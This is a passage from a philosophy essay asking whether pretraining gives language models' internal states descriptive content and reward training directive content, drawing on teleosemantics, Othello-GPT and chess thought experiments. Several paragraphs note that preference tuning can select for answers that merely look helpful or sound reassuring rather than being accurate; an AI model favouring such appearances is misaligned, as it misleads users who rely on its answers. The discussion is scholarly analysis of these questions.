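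That answer is reasonable, but Othello differs from Australia in another way. A list of moves completely determines the position, and every transcript in the training data was correct, so only the network could be wrong about the board. A document about Australia can be wrong, and then a state that tracks the facts will lead to different predictions from a state that tracks the text. Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction can select for a state that tracks the situation behind the text, but it can't show which state training would select when the text and the facts disagree.

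Coelho Mollo and Millière are cautious for related reasons. A game has a fixed set of pieces, positions and legal moves, and its rules settle exactly what counts as a mistake. Most writing has few rigid rules and no agreed list of the things it might be about. They therefore expect pretraining to produce states about the world only where predicting the text supplies the right kind of learning signal. However, they mention research that has found states in ordinary language models that carry information about the people and objects in a passage and affect what the model writes next. Such states might be a closer parallel to the board, since a story also fixes much of what is true in it.

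### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a task from its prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which the prompt paired colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen mixes. Red, for example, is 255, 0, 0. GPT-3 then had to give the code for a colour missing from the list, and it did well. The right answer depended on the colour that the name stands for, so Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a task with a standard outside language.

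The model's weights stay the same while it reads a prompt, so it is not obvious that any selection occurs. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite von Oswald and colleagues, who found that networks trained to predict sequences can develop something like a training procedure that runs within a single pass through the network. A language model that did this with the colour examples would form a temporary objective, "match the code to the colour", and activation patterns that served it would be selected over others. In the 2023 text, they call this a genuine form of learning, though its results disappear as soon as the model has finished.

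It is probably the weakest part of their case, because selection has had almost no time to give these activation patterns a function. The 2025 revision has a better version of the idea. Pretraining covers a huge variety of tasks, so it improves the model's general ability to work out a task from examples. That ability has a history of selection, even if the patterns it produces for a particular list of colours do not.

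### From the preprint to the published paper

The claim about fine-tuning has been central since 2023, but the example has changed. The preprint relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas the 2025 revision works through a toy case of direct preference optimisation. That toy case is the paper's most detailed example of post-training, and it involves no reward for anything the model has done, so the paper would be an odd one to cite for the idea that reward gives states a different direction of fit.

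In 2023, the pretraining argument was a speculative suggestion about game transcripts that came after the discussion of prompts. In the revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière make it one of their two main arguments, add the reasoning about compression, and use learning from prompts to support it. In the abstract of their 2026 article, they state the conditions on information and selection and hold that language models can meet both without images or a body.

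Looking back later in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's contents are partly "alien", because a model may track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. The Canberra state might then be about something between the capital of Australia and the word "Canberra" that we have no name for.

### What kind of content the arguments support

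A belief that Paris is the capital of France and a desire to visit Paris both refer to Paris, and Coelho Mollo and Millière use both as examples of reference. So even if they are right that training makes a model's states refer to the world, those states could still either describe the world or direct someone to change it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière write that representations involve "descriptive normativity". They mean only that representations have a standard of correctness, and so can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate, though "normativity" may suggest telling somebody what to do. A desire to visit Paris is not inaccurate if the trip never happens, so their general statement that representations have the function of representing correctly suits beliefs much better than desires.

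The table sorts Coelho Mollo and Millière's claims by what a state is about and by its direction of fit, a classification they do not use.

| | Descriptive | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **About text** | States that help to predict the next token by tracking how people use words | No claim |
| **About the world** | States that track facts after tuning for accuracy; the board states in Othello-GPT; more tentatively, states that track colours when the prompt supplies examples | Nothing worked out: a remark in 2023 about a robot's goals, and one in 2026 about models trained to act |

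Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with Bender and Koller about whether a language model can ever get from the top row to the bottom one. Almost everything they defend is in the left column, while the two-stage thesis is about getting from the left column to the right.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss direction of fit only once in the 2023 preprint, in a remark about SayCan. In this system, a language model breaks down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and a separate controller makes the robot carry them out. They point out that these steps are goals, so their direction of fit differs from that of factual statements. They suggest that this might give the language model a more complicated kind of normativity, but leave the idea for further investigation. The 2025 revision still discusses SayCan but omits the remark. In 2026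 they return to a similar idea, writing that training selected some states of robot models for helping to "make the world come out a certain way".

Tuning for accuracy does not by itself produce the directive states in the right-hand column. According to the 2023 text, it gives a model the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements. Producing a statement is doing something, but something can have a function without having directive content. A heart has the function of pumping blood, yet it contains no instruction to pump. In the toy case, the Canberra answer wins because Canberra is the capital, and nothing the model does makes it the capital. By Shea's conditions, the state behind the answer is therefore descriptive. A directive state would have to be a different one, whose job was to bring about true answers or the judges' approval.

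Helpfulness and harmlessness, the other usual aims of preference tuning, leave more room for directive states. Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap dripping. A helpful answer depends on facts about taps, which the model's states might describe, but it also changes the world if the user follows it and the dripping stops. Coelho Mollo and Millière count helpfulness as world-involving because it depends on whether the user really succeeds, but they do not ask whether selecting for that success would produce directive states. Ordinary preference tuning would select for it rather indirectly, because the judge compares two answers on a screen and never sees the tap. The model is therefore tuned towards advice that looks as if it would work.

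## Which part of training counts as selection

Preference tuning can give a model's states new functions only if it is the kind of process that confers functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat training as a form of selection, and the two-stage thesis needs the same assumption. Natural selection works on a population of animals that differ from one another. Some leave more offspring than others, and the traits that helped them do so become common. Training usually involves a single network, which a program corrects repeatedly.

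### One network and no rivals

The program corrects the network by gradient descent. For each weight *w*, it calculates ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the loss *L* would change if *w* increased. It then replaces *w* with *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a larger weight would make "Canberra" more probable in a sentence that does continue with "Canberra", and ∂*L*/∂*w* is −0.5. With η at 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.005. The program never builds a second network with the larger weight to test which of the two performs better.

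Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the crucial difference between evolution and gradient descent is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They argue that this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because in both processes it makes clear sense to talk about a goal and about normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right, since pumping blood would still explain why animals have hearts even if mutations had tended to produce stronger hearts.

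The lack of rivals is a harder problem. A trait's effects can explain why it persists only if they have already occurred, and a state that appears in a single step of gradient descent has not had any effects yet. But pretraining takes many steps. Once a weak version of the Canberra state exists, it makes "Canberra" slightly more probable, and later updates strengthen it because it does so. From then on, its effects help explain why it is there.

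Something close to the competition that Garson requires also happens inside the network. Training starts from random weights, so the network begins with a huge number of slightly different patterns. Training then strengthens the ones that reduce error and weakens or overwrites others.

On a very strict view, selection requires complete variants that compete with each other. Reinforcement learning can meet this requirement. The model often writes several answers to the same problem, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. A judge or checker scores them, and the program makes the better ones more probable. Pretraining doesn't meet the requirement, so on this view only reward training confers functions. A base model's states would then have no content, and reward training would have to supply the descriptive functions as well as the directive ones. The two-stage thesis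 would still be technically true, because the thesis is only that pretraining confers "at most" descriptive functions.

At the other extreme, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's *The Darwinian mind of the machine* describes language model training as evolution at computational speed in an environment of pure text. They think "learning" is the wrong word for it.

### What learning shares with evolution

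It may not matter whether we call training "selection" or "learning". Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds the same five elements in natural selection and in learning from feedback: something whose features can stay or change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features stay. The thing that changes is a population in evolution and a single system, such as an animal or a network, in learning. In both cases, the features that feedback preserves acquire functions.

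Some further restriction is needed, because not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. In 1976, the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the example of a gas hose with a leak that poisons anyone who tries to mend it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

Shea lists the processes that confer functions, and none of them produced the leak in the hose. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that achieve outcomes robustly, often by using representations. Butlin adds that learning processes, unlike whatever made the hole in the hose, have functions themselves, since either evolution or a designer produced them.

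Gradient descent has the features that led Shea to include learning in his list. It builds complicated abilities out of small changes, and it keeps those changes because of what they do. Shea drew up the list with brains in mind, and a list like this can look arbitrary, but it would be strange to count a rat's learning and exclude gradient descent merely because a computer calculates the changes.

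If gradient descent counts as selection, so does every stage of training, because pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning and task-reward training all use it. The stages can then differ only in what they select for.

Butlin thinks this difference matters a great deal. One of his examples is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training might give it an activation pattern that responds to pandas and makes the label "panda" more probable. That pattern has a function, but AlexNet has no goals. For Butlin, a system gets goals only if the process that shapes it depends on how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and therefore on which outputs lead to later reward. Reinforcement learning meets this condition, but pretraining doesn't. Butlin's view is the closest in the literature to the second half of the two-stage thesis. However, he attributes goals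 to whole systems and sets aside questions about representation, so he doesn't claim that reward training gives any internal state directive content.

### What training selects for

Cojocariu accepts that training language models involves genuine selection, and asks what it selects for. A frog whose detector responds to shadows goes hungry. What its state represents is part of the same world that determines whether it survives. A language model, by contrast, succeeds in training by producing suitable text. Even a judge who checks facts only compares the text with her own beliefs and returns a score. In Cojocariu's view, the model's connection with the world therefore derives from the judge's.

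To show the difference, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 of Earth's and "outside" means a lethal vacuum. The settlers soon change how they use "heavy", "breathe" and "storm", because their lives depend on their surroundings. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written by settlers. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

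But a frog in a laboratory full of moving shadows would keep snapping at them, and teleosemanticists would say that it misrepresents the shadows as food. They could treat the model's advice the same way. The advice is badly wrong on Mars, and it can be wrong only if it has content. The settlers are still learning and the model is not, but a state can keep its function without further learning. On Butlin's account, a reward-trained system remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights.

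Cojocariu's point about borrowing is harder to answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes, based on a similar doubt about selection history, that models represent word statistics and human beliefs rather than the world. One way to assess this is to look at cases where the candidates for what is represented differ. A frog gains nothing from catching a small dark object that isn't food, so selection depends on whether the object is food. When documents or judges are wrong about Australia's capital, selection depends on the text or the judges' belief.

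Philosophers disagree even about what the frog's state represents. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander holds that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects, because the state helped toads hunt flies by responding to such objects. If a toad's state can represent what triggers it rather than food, a pretrained model's state could represent a pattern of words rather than the facts that produced the pattern. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that a state that helps predict many different sentences about Canberra persists because of the fact underlying them all. Teleosemantic theories differ on how far back along the causal chain a state's content lies, so considering language models is unlikely to settle the dispute.

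The claim about human beliefs fits some kinds of fine-tuning better than others. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly claims that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. This is a fair description of preference tuning. In task-reward training, however, a computer may test a program that the model has written by running it. People write the tests, sometimes badly, but whether the program passes them does not depend on what anyone believes about it.

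If *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right, fine-tuning changes what a model's states describe, and that gives no reason to expect them to have directive content. Cojocariu's objection also concerns what states are about. If a state could have content about text alone, the objection would leave its direction of fit open. The state might represent that a letter is formal, or its function might be to make the letter formal.

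### Whether a small part of training can make the difference

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either stage of training gives internal states content about the world. His argument about pretraining uses an artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on enough text in this language would presumably predict the next token well and write convincing new text. Predicting text well therefore doesn't require any connection between words and things.

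The artificial language shows that a model can predict text without states about the world, but not that a model trained on English would have none. Text in the artificial language has no facts behind it for a model to track, apart from whatever rules generated it, whereas English text does. Othello-GPT also came to track the board even though nobody interpreted the symbols in the Othello transcripts for it.

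Grindrod argues that fine-tuning is too marginal to matter. On this argument, people ask whether language models mean anything because the models write so well, and they write well mainly because of pretraining. GPT-3, for example, improved on earlier fine-tuned models across a range of language tasks before any fine-tuning of its own. Fine-tuning was also a familiar technique long before it produced anything like today's chatbots.

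Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system's abilities are and whether its states have content are separate questions, which seems correct. Teleosemanticists think a frog's states have content, even though its abilities are modest. GPT-3's fluency may have led people to ask about content, but it needn't be part of the answer. A state's content also should not depend on what share of the budget the model's developers spent on each stage of training. In any case, task-reward training has become a large undertaking since Grindrod wrote, as DeepSeek R1 shows.

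Grindrod proposes starting from theories of linguistic meaning. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to have the shape of a sentence has not used that sentence, but an ordinary speaker can use a name meaningfully by joining a practice that other people maintain. Grindrod applies Gareth Evans's account of such practices and Millikan's theory of language, and concludes that a model's outputs are meaningful because they depend on an existing language. On Evans's account, a model can use the name "Canberra" but can't be a "producer", someone whose dealings with the city help to keep the name attached to it.

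On Grindrod's proposal, the sentence "Shut the door" has directive content because of how English works. A base model can write that sentence as well as a chatbot can, so its direction of fit doesn't depend on which stage of training led to it. But the proposal gives no content to the model's internal states. If nothing else does, there are no contentful states for the two-stage thesis to describe. Grindrod's account of the outputs can still be true if those states get their content from another source.

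### Functions from design and use

Language models are artefacts, and we don't usually look to natural selection to find out what an artefact is for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that a model's functions come from the people who make and use it. A system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if training selected only for predicting text.

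If a system has the function of doing G, and a part contributes to G by doing F, then the part derives the function of doing F from the system. One difficulty is that engineers seldom know what the parts of a network do. According to the abstract, Hurshman (2024) argues that components of opaque networks can't have functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

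*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies that intentions about the whole are enough to give its parts functions. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. On this account, the minerals had the function of forming plates because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted. Likewise, an internal state of a chatbot can have the function of carrying information about capital cities if that is how it helps the chatbot answer questions about them.

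Like a selected-effects function, a deployment function allows for malfunction and error, because the system is supposed to do something and a part can fail to contribute. The abstract claims that deployment functions have an explanatory advantage. Researchers who look for representations inside a model usually want to predict and correct its failures in the tasks people now use it for, and how a state arose seems irrelevant to that aim.

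But training history often predicts a failure. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give accurate medical information, but preference tuning favoured answers that sounded reassuring. A state that makes answers reassuring will then interfere with accuracy. We can explain this failure by what training rewarded, but not by the state's function in deployment, because the state has no function there, or at best a different one.

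Misuse raises another difficulty. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, points out that someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map. If use alone settled what a map represents, the map would represent Brussels and misuse would be impossible. Ruyant is discussing whole models and maps, but the same problem arises for a state inside a network. It would be odd if a fraudster, by using a chatbot to write plausible lies, gave the states that track the truth a new function and caused them to malfunction.

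Ruyant's solution is to appeal to norms of appropriate use, which makers or established practice can set. Someone who favours deployment functions could adopt it by counting only the uses those norms allow. In Ruyant's own view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed. Wheeler (2025) also appeals to makers in *Design Intention and Derivative Reference in Large Language Models*. He argues that their intentions can give a model's outputs meaning and make them true or false, even though the model's uses of names don't belong to the chains of communication that connect human speakers.

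If a state's function came from how the model is deployed, its direction of fit would depend on the model's job. For example, a model might have a state that responds to how polite a text is. One company uses the model to sort complaints into polite and rude, and there the state describes the complaints. Another uses the same model to write replies, and there the state helps make the replies polite, which suggests directive content. Neither company has trained the model further. If this view is right, the two-stage thesis is false, though it might seem true because developers tend to use reward-trained models for tasks that involve acting.

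### What produced a state and what keeps it

The selected-effects view doesn't settle which part of a trait's history determines its function. Early feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, but in swifts they persist partly because they make flight possible. If the selection that first produced a trait determines its function, a swift's feathers are for warmth. In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued for a "modern history" theory, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained it recently. This theory allows a swift's feathers to be for flight, and it explains why a vestigial organ can lose its function, as a kiwi's wings have lost the function of flight.

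The same choice arises when fine-tuning keeps a state that pretraining produced. This is probably common, since there is evidence that reward training mostly works with what is already in the model. In pretraining, the politeness state helped the model predict how a polite letter would continue, but it didn't make any letter polite. Suppose judges then prefer polite replies, and preference tuning preserves the state because it makes the model's replies polite. If the original selection settles the state's function, the state still only describes text as polite. On the modern-history theory, the state now has the function of making replies polite, so it is directive by Shea's conditions.

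Recent selection need not change a state's direction of fit. If task-reward training includes quiz questions, it may preserve the Canberra state because the state leads to correct answers. The state then remains descriptive, as it does after tuning for accuracy. Developers also often penalise a model during reward training for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. A state might persist mainly because of this penalty. Its recent function would then be to reproduce the earlier model's behaviour, which is closer to a descriptive function than a directive one.

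Maintenance is harder to define in a network than in a bird. In pretraining, if the model gives probability *p* to the correct token, the update pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is proportional to 0.6 when *p* is 0.4, but to only 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Training therefore makes little change to a state that already does its job well. It also makes little change to a state that is inactive on all the training examples, although that state isn't helping.

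In animals, mutations tend to degrade an organ that selection no longer protects. A model's weights do not decay on their own, although training on other tasks can disturb them and some training procedures shrink all the weights slightly at each step. So a state can survive fine-tuning even if fine-tuning did nothing to keep it. Researchers could test whether training maintains a state by damaging the state and continuing the same training. If the training restores the state, or produces something that does the same job, it was probably helping to maintain the state before the damage.

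The modern-history theory has an awkward result for idle states. If developers fine-tune a model only on algebra, the Canberra state may sit unused throughout. It would then lose its function, like the kiwi's wings, even though the model still answers questions about Australia correctly. A reasonable amendment is to base a state's function on the last stretch of training in which its effects influenced whether it stayed. The Canberra state would keep the function it got from pretraining, and the politeness state would have the one it got from the judges. This amendment suits the two-stage thesis because it means reward training can give a pretrained state a new function but need not. It also means that we can't work out how many states have acquired a new function by counting the weights that reward training changed.

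### Satisfying several theories at once

Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid choosing a theory. They take five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation and argue that language models meet each of them:

- Their states carry information about the world. In Li and colleagues' work on Othello-GPT, the successful probes had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.
- Those states affect what the model does, as researchers have shown by editing them.
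- The model reasons with them in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning.
- Relations among the states mirror relations in the world. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of only northerly or easterly positions in a grid, it could also answer correctly about southerly and westerly ones.
- Training selected the states, in roughly the way that evolution selects traits.

The advantage of this approach is that the conclusion doesn't depend on whether training is selection, since four conditions remain if it isn't. But theories that agree that a state has content may disagree about what that content is. Cojocariu raises this problem for the structure condition, pointing out that a generated image of a cat can look exactly like a photograph without having come from any cat. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that different things could share the same structure, so structure alone may not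 determine what a state represents.

We also learn little about direction of fit from the five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have states with truth conditions, so they look for descriptive content from the start. They consider desires and intentions separately, asking whether models have stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. On their approach, direction of fit depends on how a state contributes to such dispositions now, so a difference between prediction and reward would matter only if it made the finished model behave differently.

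### Identical models with different histories

Donald Davidson's Swampman is a perfect replica of a man, formed by chance in a swamp. He behaves just like the original but has no history of selection or learning, so on most teleosemantic theories his states have no content. Butlin similarly holds that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

We can construct two similar cases for language models. Before training, a program fills a network with random weights. In the Swamp LLM, these happen to equal the weights of a finished chatbot. With 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is 1 in 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion. In Lucky Pre-Training, a network reaches the chatbot's exact weights through pretraining alone, because of an extraordinary coincidence in its training documents. The actual chatbot got those weights through pretraining followed by reward training.

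| View | Swamp LLM | Lucky Pre-Training |
|---|---|---|
| The selection that first produced a state fixes its function | No state has a function | States have only the functions that prediction gave them |
| The most recent selection fixes it | No state has a function until someone trains the model further | The same, until someone trains the model with rewards |
| Design and use fix it | The same functions as the chatbot's, if people use both in the same way | The same functions as the chatbot's, if people use both in the same way |
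| Outputs get their meaning from an existing language (Grindrod) | The outputs are probably like the ant's trail, at least at first | The outputs are meaningful |
| Several conditions together (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Meets every condition except selection | Meets all five |

The Lucky Pre-Training case matters more for the two-stage thesis. If the thesis is true and the chatbot's reward training produced directive states, its lucky twin lacks those states, even though the two would answer every prompt identically and every experiment on their activations would give the same result for both.

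Many people will find this hard to believe. A defender of selected effects can reply that functions are meant to explain why a part is there and what counts as its going wrong, not to add to a system's present powers. Reward explains why the chatbot's politeness state makes replies polite, but not why the twin's does, because the twin never received any reward.

A defender can also deny that the history has to begin with evolution. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* notes that gradient descent optimised the language model, a person optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the person, but says a theory of meaning doesn't need to include this chain. This reply helps the lucky twin, since pretraining optimised it for something, but not the Swamp LLM, which nothing optimised.

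The deployment view has a similar odd result. It gives the twins the same functions if people use them in the same way, but it gives two copies of one file different functions if one company uses its copy to sort complaints and another uses its copy to write replies, even though the copies share their training and weights. Any theory that bases a system's functions on something outside the system will have some result of this kind, so the duplicates are not a special reason to reject training history as a basis for functions.

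Butlin discusses how developers could train a second network to do whatever a reward-trained system would do, by giving it examples of situations and the right responses. Butlin says that the original system is an agent and the mimic isn't. The consequences of the original's outputs shaped its training, but they affect the mimic only by helping to determine which examples it received. Developers do something similar when they train smaller models on solutions that DeepSeek R1 has written.

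If functions come from training history, the mimic's states have whatever functions its own training gave them, and that training rewarded only matching the examples. The mimic doesn't inherit functions from the original as a chick inherits a heart, because a chick gets the genes that build hearts, while the mimic gets only the original's behaviour, which its internal states may produce in a quite different way.

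Lucky Pre-Training therefore limits what research on finished models can establish. Experiments on a model's activations can show that a state makes replies polite, and that it does so in various ways. If a state's function depends on selection, however, researchers would also have to study earlier versions of the model to work out what the state was doing when training strengthened it. Only then could they tell whether making replies polite is its function.

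## The argument that prediction describes and reward directs

If every stage of training can give states functions, a difference in direction of fit between the stages has to come from what each stage selects for. Someone who wanted to defend the two-stage thesis could argue as follows:

1. Whether an internal state describes or directs depends on its function.
2. A state's function depends on what counted as success in the training that kept it.
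3. In pretraining, the target text already exists and the model's output cannot change it, so success consists in matching it.
4. In reward training, success is an outcome that the model's output helps to produce.
5. States that reward training keeps therefore have the function of producing outcomes.

If a state with the function of matching something describes, and a state with the function of producing something directs, the thesis follows.

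### Two chess networks

Suppose two chess networks have the same design and the same random starting weights. Each receives a position and gives every legal move a probability. Developers train one, the Predictor, on positions from masters' games, and after each position the training program makes the master's move more probable. The other, the Winner, plays games against copies of itself. The program makes the Winner's moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss.

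Suppose White has a fork, a knight move that attacks the black king and queen at the same time. Both trained networks favour the move, and both contain a state that activates when a fork is available and makes the move more probable. Training preserved this state in the Predictor because masters usually play a fork when they can. It preserved the state in the Winner because a fork wins the queen, and a player with an extra queen usually wins the game.

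When masters make mistakes, the Predictor and the Winner need different outputs to succeed. Suppose masters nearly always castle in some position, although castling there loses to a reply that nobody has noticed. The Predictor does well by making castling probable, and its output can't lose anybody a game. Once one of the Winner's copies finds the reply, the Winner starts losing games when it castles, so castling becomes less probable. The Predictor's probabilities have to match a record, as the detective's list does, while the Winner's moves have to bring about a win.

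A chatbot is closer to a third network, which is trained first to predict masters' moves and then to win. DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its Go program, in roughly this order. The fork state in such a network would have undergone both kinds of selection.

### From success to function

Some theories of desire support the premise that direction of fit depends on function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of them, including Millikan's, on which a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, whether or not it disposes anyone to act. On these theories, a man's desire to write to his brother has the function of getting the letter written even if he never writes it. But having the function of producing something isn't enough for directive content, since the heart has the function of pumping blood and has no directive content. The argument therefore also needs conditions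 such as Shea's or Ward's.

The premise about success in training doesn't require the fork state to be about winning, even though the Winner is rewarded for winning. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on how reinforcement learning could produce an agent with desires, compares the learning process to a demon that edits the agent's desires until they agree with the reward signal. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as crediting whatever the agent is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives.

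For example, a child gets a reward from eating candy and comes to want candy. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. She does not come to want the signals, because candy already predicted the reward, so no surprise remains to drive further learning. On this account, an agent generally does not try to maximise its reward.

So we should take a state's function to be the effect through which it contributed to success. For the fork state, that effect is something like winning queens. This is still an outcome beyond the network's own output, so the argument still holds after the correction.

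### Predicting players who have aims

The Predictor can't alter the master's move, even if it looks ahead. It might work out that the knight move wins the queen, because that helps it guess what the master played. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin considers whether a language model might likewise learn to choose a word partly by examining which words could follow it. He argues that looking ahead would not make the model an agent if it served only to predict the next word better, and not to influence what the model would read later.

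The Predictor might also represent what players want. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes documents as the work of authors with beliefs and desires, which the words so far help narrow down. Similarly, a few exchanges of pieces could indicate that White is content with a draw. A state that represents this is about a goal, but it serves to predict White's next move, and White's desire for a draw does not depend on it. The detective, too, could note that the shopper wants butter without wanting any himself.

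The premise can't establish that matching is enough for description. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that language models without fine-tuning do not even produce outputs with descriptive functions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the related claim that a pretrained model's internal states may represent things but are not beliefs, because truth is not part of their standard of correctness. If these works are right, pretraining leaves a model without the kind of description that aims at truth. The thesis allows for this by saying "at most", but then the contrast between the stages has to come almost entirely from reward training.

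### What four kinds of reward select for

Reward does change the standard that training applies. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out that pretraining responds only to how probable a word is given the words before it. Preference tuning uses criteria that concern meaning, as when judges rate answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, so it selects against an inappropriate answer because it is inappropriate. But honesty also concerns meaning, so using such criteria doesn't by itself make the resulting states directive. We have to examine each kind of reward separately.

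Whether an answer earns a reward for accuracy depends on facts that the answer did not bring about, as in the Canberra example. According to *Are language models rational?*, fine-tuning can select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, which makes truth part of their standard of correctness, so they can become beliefs. Butlin and Viebahn allow that tuning for correctness or "groundedness" may give a model's outputs descriptive functions, though they deny that such a model can assert anything, because the people it talks to cannot sanction it. On both views, description aimed at truth begins in post-training. The two-stage thesis holds that description begins in pretraining, if at all, and that reward produces direction instead.

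Rewarding accuracy can also produce a directive state. For example, a model might learn to check its arithmetic before answering, sometimes by repeating a sum and sometimes by estimating the result. A state that triggers this checking helps make the answer true rather than registering that it is true. Still, most of the states that such a reward strengthens probably track facts.

Helpfulness depends on what someone wants. If a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, the judge might prefer a firm letter that gives a date for the repair. The model needs to represent that she wants the boiler repaired, not an explanation of how boilers work. A state that does this is descriptive, because her wish doesn't depend on the model. Another state might make such letters firm, causing the model to mention the landlord's legal duties in one and leave out apologies in another. That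 state is a good candidate for directive content because it produces firmness in different ways.

A harmless reply often succeeds by leaving something out. When someone asks how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products, for example, judges prefer a reply that contains no usable recipe. One state in the model might represent the request as dangerous, and another might keep the recipe out of the reply by making the model decline, give safety advice or name the products that nobody should mix. The second state looks directive, but if it would produce the same refusal sentence in any circumstances, it is closer to what Ward calls a trigger.

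Alternatively, the model may refuse because it predicts that a character of this kind would refuse. It would then be continuing a text about a cautious assistant, much as the Predictor continues a game by a cautious player. The wording would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the refusal alone whether preference tuning has added a directive state or changed the model's description of the character.

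Task success covers two different cases. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 204, it was 204 before the model wrote anything, so rewarding the final number rewards accuracy. The working is different, because the model can choose steps that help it reach the answer. In a programming task, the model's output causes the success. The program succeeds if it sorts the list when the checker runs it, and there was nothing for it to match before the model wrote it. When the model can also run its program, read the error message and try again, its position is much like the Winner's in the middle of a game.

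The premise that success in reward training is an outcome therefore holds for all four kinds of reward only in the weak sense that the score depends on the output. The argument depends on a stronger sense, which fits programming well, helpfulness and harmlessness fairly well, and accuracy badly.

### When the outcome is only a text

Most outcomes in preference tuning are also confined to the text. In single-turn tuning, the model writes one response to each prompt, and the next prompt doesn't depend on that response. When the response is a tenant's letter about a dripping tap, the judge never sees the tap and the landlord never receives the letter. If firm letters scored well, training kept the internal state because it made letters firm, whether or not firm letters lead to repairs.

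On a selected-effects view, the state's directive content would then be "make the letter firm" rather than "get the boiler fixed". If the reward model also scored long letters higher, training would keep a state that made letters long, even if landlords stopped reading after the first paragraph.

This limits what a directive state is about, but the state is still directive. A firm letter doesn't exist until the model writes it, and a state can have the function of producing one. A defender of the thesis can therefore accept that single-turn tuning yields directive content about text, and expect directive content about files, programs or customers only where training lets the model's actions affect them.

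### Learning to act for later reward

Butlin's account of agency gives the best support for a real difference between matching and producing. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck when its visual system is in the state that goes with red pellets. On Dretske's theory, its pecking is now an action, because the fact that the state indicated pellets helps explain why the bird learned to peck in that state. Butlin objects that the image classifier AlexNet, which he thinks has no goals, meets the same conditions with the activation pattern it has for pandas.

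In his view, the classifier lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. He illustrates this sensitivity with a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody told it the right action. Some actions earn no points immediately but are necessary for reaching a situation where the system can earn many, so it had to learn which actions led there.

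The method passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions. Suppose a chess network rates a quiet rook move at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, plays it, and then rates its best move in the next position at 0.8. No reward has arrived yet, but the second rating is 0.3 higher, so training raises the rook move's rating by some fraction of that difference. After many games, credit for a win reaches moves made long before it.

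The Predictor's training included nothing like this. A master's quiet rook move counted as much as the checkmate 20 moves later, because each was one more move to match. On Butlin's account, therefore, the Winner is an agent, but the Predictor and base models are not.

Agency in this sense doesn't imply directive states, however. Butlin counts systems that learn by Monte Carlo control as agents. This method averages the total reward that has followed each choice in each situation, so a system that uses it need not represent where its actions lead. The Winner learns in much the same way, so on Butlin's account it could have the goal of winning even if no single state inside it represents that goal.

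Systems that search through possible sequences of actions are more promising. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes minimal agency from a form of agency that he thinks we may reasonably call action for reasons. Systems are capable of action for reasons if they use a model of their environment to look ahead. R-Max, an algorithm he discusses in the earlier paper, keeps one table of where each action is likely to lead and another of how much reward to expect there, then picks the action that begins the best sequence. If a language model contained something similar, researchers would at least know where to look for the part that describes and the part that selects.

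Single-turn tuning is an awkward case for Butlin. He excludes systems that solve bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to learn which pays best, but pulling a lever doesn't change the machines. If we count a chatbot's whole response as one output, single-turn tuning is a bandit problem, because the response receives a score and doesn't affect the next prompt.

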